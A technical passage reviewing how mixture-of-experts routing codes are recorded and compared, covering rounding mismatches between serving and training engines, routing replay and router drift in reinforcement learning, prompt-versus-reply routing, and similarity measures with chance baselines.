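Many studies generate replies first, then record the codes by running each finished reply through the model in one prefill pass. With exact arithmetic, this would reproduce the codes of live decoding, because the text is the same and each token attends only to earlier tokens. But computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

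Graphics chips add long lists of numbers in different orders depending on the size of the job. An engine may therefore use different routines for prefill and decode. The number of other requests in the batch can also change the routine, so other users' traffic can affect the last digits of a result.

In most models these errors barely matter, but top-k routing can magnify them when two experts nearly tie for the last place. If experts 6 and 1 in the toy layer had logits of 1.500 and 1.499, an error of 0.002 could change the code from {3, 6} to {1, 3}. BF16, a common 16-bit format, represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128, so both logits would round to 1.5 and tie. Running a different expert changes the hidden state by much more than a rounding error, which can alter routing at later layers and for later tokens that attend to this one.

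Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which adds larger errors, so codes from a quantised copy of Qwen3.6 may not match codes from the original.

Ma and colleagues measured the combined effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used SGLang, a serving engine, to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems and recorded the experts selected for every token, including prompt tokens. They then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training models, and compared the selections.

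- At a given token and layer, the two engines selected different sets of experts about 10 percent of the time.
- For 94 percent of tokens, the selections differed in at least one of the 48 layers.
- An average token had about 6 differing expert choices. Since a token's code contains 384 choices, this is less than 2 percent of them.

The apparent reproducibility of routing therefore depends heavily on the unit of comparison. A study that requires a token's whole code to match would find almost no matches, while one that counts individual experts would find nearly complete agreement.

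The differences were not spread evenly. If each layer had an independent 10 percent chance of differing, more than 99 percent of tokens would have differed in at least one layer, so the differences must have been concentrated in some tokens. In a further analysis, Ma and colleagues found that digits and mathematical symbols differed most. The token "0" had about 17 differing choices on average. They suggest that hidden states change more sharply during calculation, but they did not test this. The difference grew with depth, from 0.02 at the first layer to a peak of 0.21 at layer 36, before falling in the last few layers.

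These figures compare two engines, one that generated the text token by token and one that processed it all at once. They do not measure how often a single engine would produce different routing codes if it processed its own reply again, which is the number most routing studies need.

vLLM's test script can at least check whether one engine repeats itself. It generates replies to the same prompts twice, with random sampling turned off and a batch-invariant mode turned on, which is meant to make results independent of the other requests in the batch. By default it accepts a mismatch of up to 5 percent. It counts every token after the first difference as a mismatch, which makes it strict. But it compares only the sum of each token's expert numbers, so it would miss a change from {3, 6} to {2, 7}.

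### Replaying recorded codes

The mismatch first drew attention as a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model writes replies, a program scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often use a fast serving engine to write the replies and a separate training engine to update the model. If the two engines select different experts, the update may change an expert that was not used to write the reply and miss one that was.

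Ma and colleagues proposed rollout routing replay, or R3, which records the experts during generation and forces the training engine to use them. The training engine still computes its own logits s, and uses them to weight the recorded experts:

gate weight of expert i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the recorded experts j)

Suppose the serving engine recorded {3, 6} in the toy layer, but the training engine's logits are 2.50 for expert 3, 1.50 for expert 1 and 1.49 for expert 6. Ordinary training would run experts 1 and 3, but replay runs experts 3 and 6, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because these weights are computed from the training engine's own logits, training can keep adjusting the router.

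To test the repair, Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two engines gave to about 20 million reply tokens. They estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the engines agree exactly. Replay cut it from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. Replay changed only which experts ran, so this is causal evidence that routing differences produced about half of the disagreement. Replay reduced large disagreements much more. In a separate measurement, the share of tokens whose probability differed more than twofold between the engines fell from about 254 to 6 per million.

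Replay also stabilised training. One version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained without replay using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, collapsed after 60 steps. Its best average on four mathematics benchmarks was 62.2 percent. With replay, it trained for the full 180 steps and reached 71.8 percent. A related run with the router's parameters frozen also collapsed, so changes to the router during training cannot be the only cause of the collapse.

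The benefit of replay varies between systems. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B's log-probabilities by about 38 percent, but that the reward curves were the same with and without it. Replay made each training step 32 percent slower in one system and 1.9 percent slower in the other, so the slowdown depends mainly on how the software moves the codes. RadixArk supports replay but left it off in its main demonstration, and notes that it may help little when generation and training run at the same time, because the mismatch then has many other causes.

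### Router drift

When generation and training overlap, the model that learns from a reply may be several updates ahead of the model that wrote it. Its routing then differs because of changed parameters as well as rounding. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "router drift" for any difference in routing between generation and training, and give each reply a drift score. For each layer, they calculate the share of all selections that went to each expert, once for generation and once for training. They add up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, halve the total, and average the result over the layers. A score of 0 means that each expert received the same share both times, and 1 means that no expert was used both times.

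Suppose a two-token reply has the codes {3, 6} and {2, 5} during generation, and {1, 3} and {2, 5} during training. Expert 6's share falls from 1/4 to 0 and expert 1's rises from 0 to 1/4, so the score for this layer is 0.25. The score doesn't depend on which token used which expert, so if the two tokens had instead swapped codes between generation and training, every selection would have changed but the score would be 0.

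Jin and colleagues also show that different routing codes can produce identical token probabilities. Suppose two experts return the same output for a given hidden state and receive the same gate weight. Swapping one for the other changes the routing code and which expert learns from the token, but it does not change the layer's output or anything the model computes afterwards. This is a constructed case, and they do not measure how often near-identical experts occur in practice. It still shows that reproducing a reply, even with its exact probabilities, does not prove that the codes were reproduced.

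Jin and colleagues use the same reasoning to criticise replay. If the current router would choose expert 1 but the recorded choice is expert 6, replay does not train expert 1 on that token. They call this a bias because the update differs from the one the current model's routing would give. Ma and colleagues regard as noise any updates to experts that were not used to write the reply. The two groups disagree about whether training should follow the computation that produced the reply or the one the current model would perform.

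Jin and colleagues instead leave the routing unchanged and discard the 8 percent of replies with the most drift. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with overlapping generation and training, using 8-bit numbers for the former and 16-bit numbers for the latter. Their method averaged 65.4 percent on two sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 60.9 percent for replay. But it included a correction for differences in token probabilities, which the replay run lacked. The fairer comparison is with that correction alone, which averaged 59.9 percent. On a set of logic puzzles, the three methods scored within a point of one another.

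### What a routing study should report

To repeat a routing study, other researchers need more than the model's name and the prompts:

- the exact copy of the model, its number format, and the name and version of the software that ran it
- whether the recorder read the logits or the final selection, which layers it covered, and what it did with shared experts
- the token numbers of the full input and output, including the special tokens that the chat format adds
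- whether the codes come from live decoding or from re-reading, and how the study handled cached tokens
- whether each code belongs to the token the model read or the token it predicted
- the sampling settings, the batch size, and whether other requests ran at the same time

The study should also record the codes for the same text at least twice under the conditions it used, and report the share of expert choices that changed. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two prompts comes from the prompts or from rounding.

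## How routing differs between the prompt and the reply

A prompt's routing codes are available before the model writes anything. If they predicted the reply's codes, researchers could skip generation, the slow part of most experiments. The prompt's codes predict roughly which experts the reply will use most, but they are poor at predicting how the replies to two similar prompts will differ. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even prompts on unrelated subjects use nearly the same experts.

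The same routers run in both phases, so apart from rounding, the difference comes from the text.

### Similar prompts with different replies

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts on Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned mixture-of-experts model. One pair asked for explanations of different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third asked for solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in different languages. For each text, they calculated the share of selections that went to each expert. They then compared the two lists of shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists match exactly, and repeated the comparison as the replies grew longer.

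During prefill, expert usage was nearly identical within all three pairs. Once the model began to reply, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, which could not be predicted from expert usage during prefill. Wang and colleagues concluded that studies of expert specialisation need to use complete replies.

The experiment used only three pairs, and part of the result follows from how the prompts are built. Two prompts that differ only in a final instruction have identical codes up to that instruction. An instruction such as "answer in Chinese" barely changes the prompt's average but can change every token of the reply. The experiment also does not show whether the codes of the last few prompt tokens alone would have predicted the split.

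### What the prompt does predict

Prompt routing predicts reply routing better when the prompts vary more. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted how often each expert ran at each layer for the prompt and for the reply, then correlated the two sets of counts. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on two collections of requests, one of benchmark tasks in code, mathematics, medicine and law, and one of real chat messages in many languages. With 1,000 requests for each model and collection, the average correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, with a mean of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.18 when they paired prompts with replies to other prompts. A correlation of 0.69 means that the prompt's counts account for about half of the variation in the reply's counts.

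They also tested whether prompts with similar routing lead to replies with similar routing. For random pairs of requests, they computed the rank correlation between the distance between the two prompts' usage and the distance between the two replies' usage. The correlation depended on how they summarised the prompt's routing.

| Summary of the prompt's routing | Rank correlation with the reply |
|---|---|
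| Whether each expert ran at all | 0.470 |
| Router probabilities, added up over tokens | 0.673 |
| Number of times each expert ran | 0.749 |
| The same counts, with more weight on rarely used experts | 0.764 |

Counts of selected experts predicted the reply better than the router's probabilities did, even though the probabilities also cover the experts that did not run.

These results are compatible with the Ling-mini experiment. Random pairs of requests often differ in subject or language, and a reply usually has the same subject and language as its prompt. The Ling-mini prompts had nearly identical usage, so there was almost no variation to base a prediction on.

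The prompt's codes may also reveal more than its broad subject. In a serving test, Choi and colleagues used them to send similar requests to the same machine, so that the replies could share experts. On the benchmark tasks, this cut the median time per token by 1.4 to 4.6 percent compared with sorting requests by their true subject labels. But the two methods also balanced the machines' workloads differently, which could explain some of the gain. The replies stopped at 512 tokens, much shorter than the reasoning that models write for hard problems.

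*KEEP* (Kleinegger and Alistarh, 2026) measured how much each expert contributed, rather than how often it ran, by multiplying its gate weight by the size of its output and averaging over the tokens it processed. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the top quarter of experts for the prompt and the top quarter for the reply overlapped by 59 percent, and the top halves by 72 percent. Random choices would give 25 and 50 percent. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave similar figures, but all these figures are averages over only 24 prompts.

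Some of the differences in routing between prompt and reply are regular enough to learn. Suppose a model uses expert 3 heavily when it reads mathematics problems and expert 6 heavily when it writes solutions. Heavy use of expert 3 in the prompt then predicts heavy use of expert 6 in the reply, even if expert 6 has not run yet. Kleinegger and Alistarh fitted a matrix T for each layer to capture such relations, using 3,584 prompts and the model's own replies. If r is the list of shares that the experts received in the prompt, rT gives each expert's predicted importance in the reply.

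In a test of the predictions, Qwen3.6 processed each prompt with all its experts available, then generated its reply with the experts of lowest predicted importance blocked.

| Experts available during the reply | Chosen for each prompt | Same set for every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Half | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| A quarter | 77.7% | 68.0% |

The figures are average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. This intervention shows that the half predicted from the prompt is nearly sufficient for the reply. The table does not show how much of the advantage comes from the individual prompt, for two reasons. The shares in r add up to one, so the matrix can also learn a constant ranking of experts that are useful in most replies. The fixed sets also came from a different scoring method.

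Predicting which experts each coming token will use is harder than predicting how often each expert will be used over a whole reply. Some systems keep most experts in slow memory and fetch them in advance. *MELINOE* (2026) reports that learned predictors often help only marginally in these systems, because routing is so noisy that the system discards experts before it can reuse them.

### Late-layer collapse in gpt-oss-20b

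Wang and colleagues found a sharper contrast between the phases in gpt-oss-20b. They gave it a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, and a 2,500-token Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. During prefill, the model's later layers used nearly the same experts for both texts, which they call router collapse. As the model worked on its answer to the exam question, its expert usage diverged from that for the Wimbledon passage, first in the deepest layers.

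They then checked whether the experts that prompts rarely used were needed. They used a single hand-written paragraph to find the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each late layer, then blocked the other 20 and measured the change in the model's loss, which rises when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Blocking experts in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 percent on prompts from four subjects. When the text included a reply, the loss rose substantially, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written that reply. The blocked experts therefore matter for predicting replies but hardly matter for predicting prompts.

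Percentage increases in loss may exaggerate the difference between the prompt and the reply. A model usually predicts its own replies better than a user's words, so its loss on replies starts lower, and the same absolute rise is a larger percentage of it.

### Explaining the collapse

Wang and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes from the fixed way gpt-oss begins its replies. Its chat format starts each reply with a marker that opens a reasoning section, and the reasoning often starts with the same words. The model began "We need to summarize the text" when asked to summarize the Wimbledon passage, and "We need to interpret the problem" when given the exam question. The last layers' hidden states largely determine the next token, so predictable openings should lead to similar hidden states and therefore similar choices of experts.

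Two comparisons support this explanation. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, an instruction-tuned model that does not write out reasoning first, showed no comparable collapse. Removing the chat template, the standard text that surrounds each message, reduced the collapse in gpt-oss-20b. Usage still became more alike with depth, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a general tendency of hidden states to converge in deep layers.

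However, only the last prompt token predicts the first token of the reply. The exam question has 411 tokens, so the other 410 account for nearly all of its expert counts. Developers usually do not train chat models to predict the user's words, so the late layers may be free to compute information for the reply at those positions too. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Other evidence suggests that a reasoning format alone does not cause this difference between prompt and reply. On ten exam questions, the late hidden states of gpt-oss-20b were less alike when the text included the replies than when it had only the questions. A dense reasoning model from another developer showed no clear difference of this kind.

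Convergence does not require a reasoning format either. Wang and colleagues repeated input texts up to 12 times, which strengthens the component that all the hidden states share. In models that do not collapse naturally, this made expert usage increasingly similar across domains, until it was almost as similar as within a single domain. In a related test on an instruction-tuned model, two repeated inputs still led to different continuations, one about AI companies and the other about the mathematics of diffusion. Similar expert usage therefore does not mean that a model will write similar text.

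The collapse in gpt-oss-20b is thus better established than its cause. Wang and colleagues report no test for it in the Qwen models.

### The same problem solved by different writers

A reply's routing also depends on which model wrote it. Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each text at each layer, they kept the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of the selections, and compared these sets by Jaccard overlap.

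| Pair of solutions | Expert overlap |
|---|---|
| Same problem, different writers | about 60% |
| Different problems, same writer | about 60% |
| Same problem, same writer, separate attempts | much higher |

The pattern held at every layer. A writer's style and choice of method therefore affected the codes about as much as the problem did. The comparison does not include pairs in which both the writer and the problem differ. If those pairs also overlapped by 60 percent, that would be the usual overlap between two competition solutions, and sharing only the problem or only the writer would make no difference.

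This matters when researchers record a model's codes on text it did not write. Solutions written by another model may activate experts that the model being studied would seldom use in its own solutions to the same problems.

### Continuity within a reply

Neighbouring tokens share many experts. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, measured this on replies to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, adjacent tokens shared 43.1 percent of their experts, or about 3.4 of 8. If each token were routed independently, based only on how often each expert is used, they would share 11.9 percent. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the figures were 44.7 and 9.8 percent. Averaged over eight models, the overlap fell from 35.1 percent for adjacent tokens to 26.4 percent for tokens three positions apart. *Speculative Decoding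 for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) collects other measurements for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which range from 44 to 48 percent.

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that over 256 generated tokens, the set of active experts changed at nearly every token in gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. But replacing a single expert counts as a change, so the codes of neighbouring tokens can share many experts even though they almost never match exactly.

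How far the overlap exceeds chance depends on the model's design. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) found nearly twice the overlap that random routing would give. Based on figures from Ranjan and colleagues, the overlap is about 7 times what chance would give for Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 1.4 times for Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts and so has a lot of overlap by chance.

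Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading*, measured continuity over longer stretches, which they call local routing consistency. Their first measure, segment routing best performance, shows how well a fixed group of experts could serve every token in a segment. Suppose four tokens in the toy layer have the codes {3, 6}, {3, 6}, {3, 5} and {1, 3}. The fixed group {3, 6} covers 6 of the 8 selections. It also makes 8 predictions (2 experts for each of 4 tokens), of which 6 are correct. The score is the F1 score, which penalises both missed selections and unnecessary experts:

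F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions + actual selections) = 2 × 6 / (8 + 8) = 0.75

Using expert 3 alone would give 0.67, and {3, 5, 6} would give 0.70, so 0.75 is the best score for this segment. For a whole model, Liang and colleagues find the best score over all segments. They include an expert in a segment's group if it runs there at least a set number of times.

The second measure, segment cache best hit rate, is the share of needed experts that are already in a hypothetical fast memory, which can hold only some of a layer's experts. To make room, this memory discards the experts that the next m tokens will use least. A real system does not have the coming tokens in advance, so its hit rate would usually be lower.

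The table gives results for five of the 20 models tested, using a cache that holds twice as many experts as each token uses. Hit rates are the midpoints of the reported 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Best F1, 16-token segments | Experts held in fast memory | Hit rate, m = 16 | Hit rate, m = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.1% | 16 of 128 | 77% | 64% |
| OLMoE | 50.9% | 16 of 64 | 74% | 63% |
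| Mixtral-8x7B | 49.4% | 4 of 8 | 74% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.9% | 12 of 64 | 58% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 30.7% | 8 of 60 | 46% | 30% |

Qwen3 matches Mixtral's hit rate with an eighth of its experts in fast memory, whereas Mixtral needs half, so Qwen3's routing is more consistent than its hit rate alone suggests. Qwen3's routing was more consistent on Wikipedia and other general text than on mathematics and code.

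Liang and colleagues also trained small models to find out what affects consistency. The best F1 score was 43.6 percent with the usual load-balancing penalty, 56.4 percent without it and 36.4 percent with a penalty ten times as strong. Replacing two routed experts with shared ones lowered the score to 38.8 percent. Unlike Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 have a shared expert, so they may be less consistent, but Liang and colleagues did not test them.

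All these scores come from existing texts, cut into 512-token pieces, rather than from the models' own replies. Most are for base models, although further training for chat made little difference in the three models where Liang and colleagues checked.

### What a prompt-only study can answer

Codes from prefill are direct evidence of how a model processes a prompt. They are enough to test whether two kinds of prompt are routed to different experts, or to classify prompts. *RouteScan* (2026), a safety-auditing method, uses only the number of prompt tokens that each expert processes. With calibration on the same model's replies, prompt codes can also roughly predict which experts a reply will rely on.

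Recordings of the prompt alone cannot show which experts run while a model refuses a request, makes a mistake or corrects itself, because these things happen in the reply. For instance, an experiment that records Qwen3.5 only while it reads prompts about itself tests how it processes those prompts, but not how it routes its own statements about itself. An expert can also be important even if it does not run during the prompt, as with the blocked experts in gpt-oss-20b.

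Questions about the reply need codes from the reply itself. Recording them, live or by re-reading, costs little more than generating the text.

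## How codes are compared across prompts

If a model routes prompts by task, two programming prompts should share more experts than a programming prompt and a bedtime story. Testing this requires a measure of similarity and an estimate of how similar unrelated prompts would be. Scores can differ widely depending on the measure; the two short traces below score 0.50 on one common measure and 0.86 on another.

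### Measures

Suppose prompts A and B have three tokens each, and a layer with 8 experts gives them these codes.

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 4} | {1, 4} |
| 2 | {1, 5} | {2, 4} |
| 3 | {1, 4} | {1, 4} |

The Jaccard overlap of two codes S and T is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The Jaccard similarity is 1 for the first and third tokens and 0 for the second, so the mean per-token Jaccard is 0.67. This measure requires a rule for pairing tokens. Pairing by position works for prompts of equal length, but one inserted word misaligns every later pair. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and used a text-matching tool to line up the tokens despite extra comments and blank lines.

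The set Jaccard applies the same formula to all the experts each prompt used. Prompt A used {1, 4, 5} and prompt B used {1, 2, 4}, so they share 2 of the 4 experts used in total and score 0.50. An expert that ran once counts as much as one that ran a thousand times, so some studies compare only the leading experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) does this for pairs of subjects at each layer.

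The weighted Jaccard takes account of how often each expert ran. If a(e) and b(e) are the numbers of times expert e ran for the two prompts, then

weighted Jaccard = Σ min(a(e), b(e)) / Σ max(a(e), b(e))

Expert 1 ran three times for A and twice for B, so it adds 2 to the numerator and 3 to the denominator. Summed over all experts, the ratio is 4/8 = 0.50. If the texts differ in length, the comparison should use each expert's share of the selections instead of its count. *From Concentration to Differentiation and Back* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sums gate weights instead of counting selections, so an expert that contributed more to the output has more influence on the result.

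Cosine similarity compares routing signatures. Avinash defines a signature as each expert's share of all the selections at a layer. In order of expert number, A's signature is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/6, 0, 0, 0) and B's is (1/3, 1/6, 0, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their cosine is

cos(a, b) = Σ a(e)b(e) / (√Σ a(e)² × √Σ b(e)²) = 0.86

For a whole model, Avinash averages the cosines of the layers.

The scores differ because the measures penalise different things. Cosine depends mostly on the experts that ran most often, here 1 and 4, so the single uses of experts 2 and 5 hardly affect it. Set Jaccard gives those single uses full weight. Weighted Jaccard gives them less weight but also penalises the unequal use of experts 1 and 4. Its match with set Jaccard here is a coincidence. Only per-token Jaccard depends on the order of the codes, and it would fall to 0.56 if B's second code came first.

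Routing entropy also appears in many comparisons, but it measures how widely a text spreads its selections rather than which experts it uses. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) computes it for each language and layer from the experts' shares p(e):

H = −Σ p(e) log p(e)

A and B both have an entropy of 1.46 bits, although they use different experts. Two prompts with no expert in common could also have equal entropies.

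Some researchers use the same name for the entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token, before it selects experts. For the toy token with hidden state (2, 1), whose probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.52, this entropy is 2.07 bits. Dividing by the maximum, log₂ 8 = 3, gives a normalised entropy of 0.69. This measures how evenly the router spreads probability across experts for one token, so it can be low throughout a text that uses a very wide range of experts overall.

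### Chance levels

Suppose a router with 128 experts picks 8 at random for each of two tokens. Each expert in the first set has an 8/128 chance of being in the second, so the sets share 8 × 8/128 = 0.5 experts on average. Together they contain an average of 15.5 different experts, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5/15.5, or 0.03. In general, two random codes that each contain k of n experts share k²/n experts on average.

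| Model | Experts (n) | Selected (k) | Shared by chance | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

An overlap of 0.07 is therefore what chance would give in OLMoE, but about four times the chance level in Qwen3.5.

These figures assume that the router uses all experts equally, which real routers do not. If p(e) is the share of tokens that use expert e, two unrelated tokens share Σ p(e)² experts on average. At layer 14 of Qwen3.5, Hayashi and colleagues found one expert that ran for 67 percent of the tokens in their programs. That expert alone adds 0.67² = 0.45 to the average number shared, more than the 0.25 that all 256 experts would add if the router used them equally.

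Chance similarity also rises with the length of the text. In a long text nearly every expert runs at least once, so the set Jaccard of two long texts approaches 1 whatever they are about. Cosine rises too, because random fluctuations average out and both signatures become flat. For t tokens routed evenly and at random, the expected cosine is approximately

t / (t + n/k − 1)

In OLMoE, where n/k = 8, chance alone would give these scores:

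| Tokens in each text | Set Jaccard | Cosine of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Real routing spreads tokens less evenly across experts, but the set Jaccard still quickly becomes less useful as the number of tokens grows. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62 percent of a layer's experts and batches of 64 used 95 percent. With that much coverage, two unrelated groups of tokens would have a set Jaccard of about 0.45 at 32 tokens and 0.90 at 64.

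Cosines are hard to compare between models for a related reason. They depend on how evenly each model uses its experts. In *DBES*, Wang and colleagues score a subject's "domain isolation" as one minus its average cosine with the other subjects. The scores ran from 0.44 to 0.64 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B and from 0.22 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1, and they concluded that Qwen divides subjects among its experts more than DeepSeek does. But DeepSeek also uses its experts more evenly, and two nearly flat signatures have a high cosine even if their small peaks fall on different experts. Subtracting the average share from each signature before taking the cosine would remove this effect and make the measure a correlation.

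### Baselines taken from the data

The formulas assume that experts are used equally often, so researchers often build a baseline from the traces instead. A permutation baseline renumbers the experts at random within each layer. Prompt B's codes might become {3, 7}, {3, 5}, {3, 7}. One expert still runs three times, another twice and a third once, but any match with prompt A's codes is now due to chance.

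Chen and colleagues compared routing within groups of 64 replies to the same question. As the replies grew longer, their routing diverged and then became more alike. This pattern was prominent in 98.5 percent of 3,105 groups. As a control, the researchers permuted the expert numbers separately in each reply and layer, after which the pattern was prominent in none of the groups. The pattern therefore depended on which experts the replies shared, not only on how concentrated each reply's routing was.

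A load-balancing baseline replaces the router's choices with evenly distributed random ones, keeping the total number of selections at each layer the same. It measures how similar the codes would be if the router only balanced the load.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) uses a third kind of baseline to compare classes of objects in images. Some classes use experts that nearly every class uses, which raises all their overlaps. The paper therefore measures how far a pair's Jaccard overlap exceeds the two classes' typical overlap with others, in standard deviations across all pairs.

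### Routing signatures of four tasks

In March 2026, Avinash tested whether OLMoE's signatures differ by task, using 20 prompts each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, 80 in total. The model generated 32 tokens for each prompt, and Avinash recorded the experts for the prompt and the reply. Each signature has 1,024 numbers, one for every expert at every layer.

The average cosine was 0.84 (standard deviation 0.09) for pairs of prompts from the same category and 0.62 (standard deviation 0.17) for pairs from different categories. The gap equals 1.44 pooled standard deviations, a large effect by convention. Avinash then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the category from the signature. Over five rounds, each holding out a different fifth of the prompts for testing, it classified 74 of the 80 prompts correctly (92.5 percent), compared with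 the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The load-balancing baseline fell between the two averages. By the formula above, random, balanced routing over 32 tokens would give a cosine of about 0.82, so the score of 0.84 within categories is unremarkable on its own. The score across categories is better evidence because it is below the baseline, so prompts from different categories must have concentrated their selections on different experts.

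Nuriyev and Kulp's reconstructions showed that the codes carry much of the wording. The classifier's accuracy may therefore reflect vocabulary, though Avinash calls it striking because the classifier was given no words. Code is full of brackets and keywords, and stories are full of names and past-tense verbs, so a router that responded only to individual tokens, and not to the task, could produce four distinct groups of signatures. The permutation and load-balancing baselines cannot rule this out, because both destroy every link between text and experts, including the link through vocabulary.

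The categories differed least in the early layers, where a hidden state is still close to the token itself, and most around layer 13, which is some evidence against a pure vocabulary effect. But the late layers also help predict the next token, so their routing could reflect the vocabulary the model is about to write.

A direct test would be to run a word-count classifier on the same 80 texts. If it also reached about 92 percent, the signatures would have added nothing beyond the words. A stronger test would separate task from vocabulary by including, for example, a story about a sorting algorithm. Its signature should resemble those of other stories if routing follows task, and those of code prompts if routing follows vocabulary. Avinash ran neither test, and presents the study as correlational, with one model and one small set of prompts.

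### Batching similar prompts

In *MoE expert co-activations*, Cowan tested the reverse question, whether similar texts lead to similar routing, on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The experiment took place at Doubleword, a company that runs models on large batches of requests. When a chip processes a batch, it must load every expert that any request needs, and requests that need the same expert at the same step share one load. Cowan recorded the experts used for 1,000 prompts, during prefill and up to 256 decode steps, and compared ways of grouping the prompts.

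| How the prompts were grouped | Reduction in expert loads compared with random batches |
|---|---|
| By the experts they actually used | 21.3% |
| By text similarity, after training the text model on routing data | 15.6% |
| By text similarity alone | 12.4% |

The first row is a practical upper limit, since a real system does not know in advance which experts a prompt will use. For the other rows, a small text-embedding model turned each prompt into a vector, and prompts with similar vectors went into the same batch. The trained version of this model learned from 30,000 examples to make the similarity of two prompts' vectors match the Jaccard overlap of the experts those prompts used.

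Text similarity predicts shared routing both within and between prompt categories. On a mixture of chat, code, mathematics and instruction prompts, sorting by category saved only about half as much as the trained model did. On WildChat, which contains only chat prompts, the trained model still saved 12.3 percent. Speed on WildChat improved by less, 5.4 percent, because the experts account for only about 43 percent of the work.

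This is evidence of prediction, and it holds on prompts from a source that the text model was not trained on. It does not show whether the codes reflect topic or vocabulary, because prompts with similar embeddings tend to share both.

### Shared words

Hayashi and colleagues found that routing codes overlapped more when the tokens matched. They had Qwen3.5 write 851 C programs from a single prompt and compared programs that compiled to identical instructions. The codes overlapped by 0.65 on average where two such programs had the same token (roughly 6.3 of 8 experts shared) and by 0.18 where the tokens differed (roughly 2.4 shared). Context also mattered, since codes for identical tokens overlapped by only 0.48 when the programs compiled differently.

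With the first two figures, a pair of texts with the same token at 30 percent of positions would average 0.32 and a pair with the same token at 10 percent would average 0.23, a difference that would come from vocabulary alone.

One remedy is to compare only tokens that occur in every group of texts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, only 6 to 11 different tokens, depending on the model, occurred in all 18 groups, although they made up 9 to 16 percent of the text. Comparing only these tokens in Qwen3.5 raised the overlap of important neurons between subjects from 20 to 30 percent, so common words accounted for some of what the subjects had in common. Overlap within a subject remained much higher.

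Another remedy is to hold a single token fixed. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* did this with the token that ends Qwen's replies and the marker that opens the final answer in gpt-oss. In gpt-oss, the codes that produced the marker separated replies written at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with less than 1 percent contamination between levels, although the preceding text also differed.

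### Templates

Prompts in the same category often share whole phrases. Zhang (2026) withdrew a finding for this reason in *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching*. Zhang had written requests for Qwen3-30B-A3B in six categories of work, such as equipment maintenance and legal questions. Each category had one fixed instruction, and each request contained different data. The requests did not use the model's chat template, so the model often began by continuing the instruction. In one category, 4 of the 16 replies were identical for all 63 recorded tokens.

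Expert overlap between requests about equipment maintenance averaged 0.229. Among pairs of replies with the same token at fewer than 5 percent of positions, it was 0.092, close to the 0.078 for requests from different categories.

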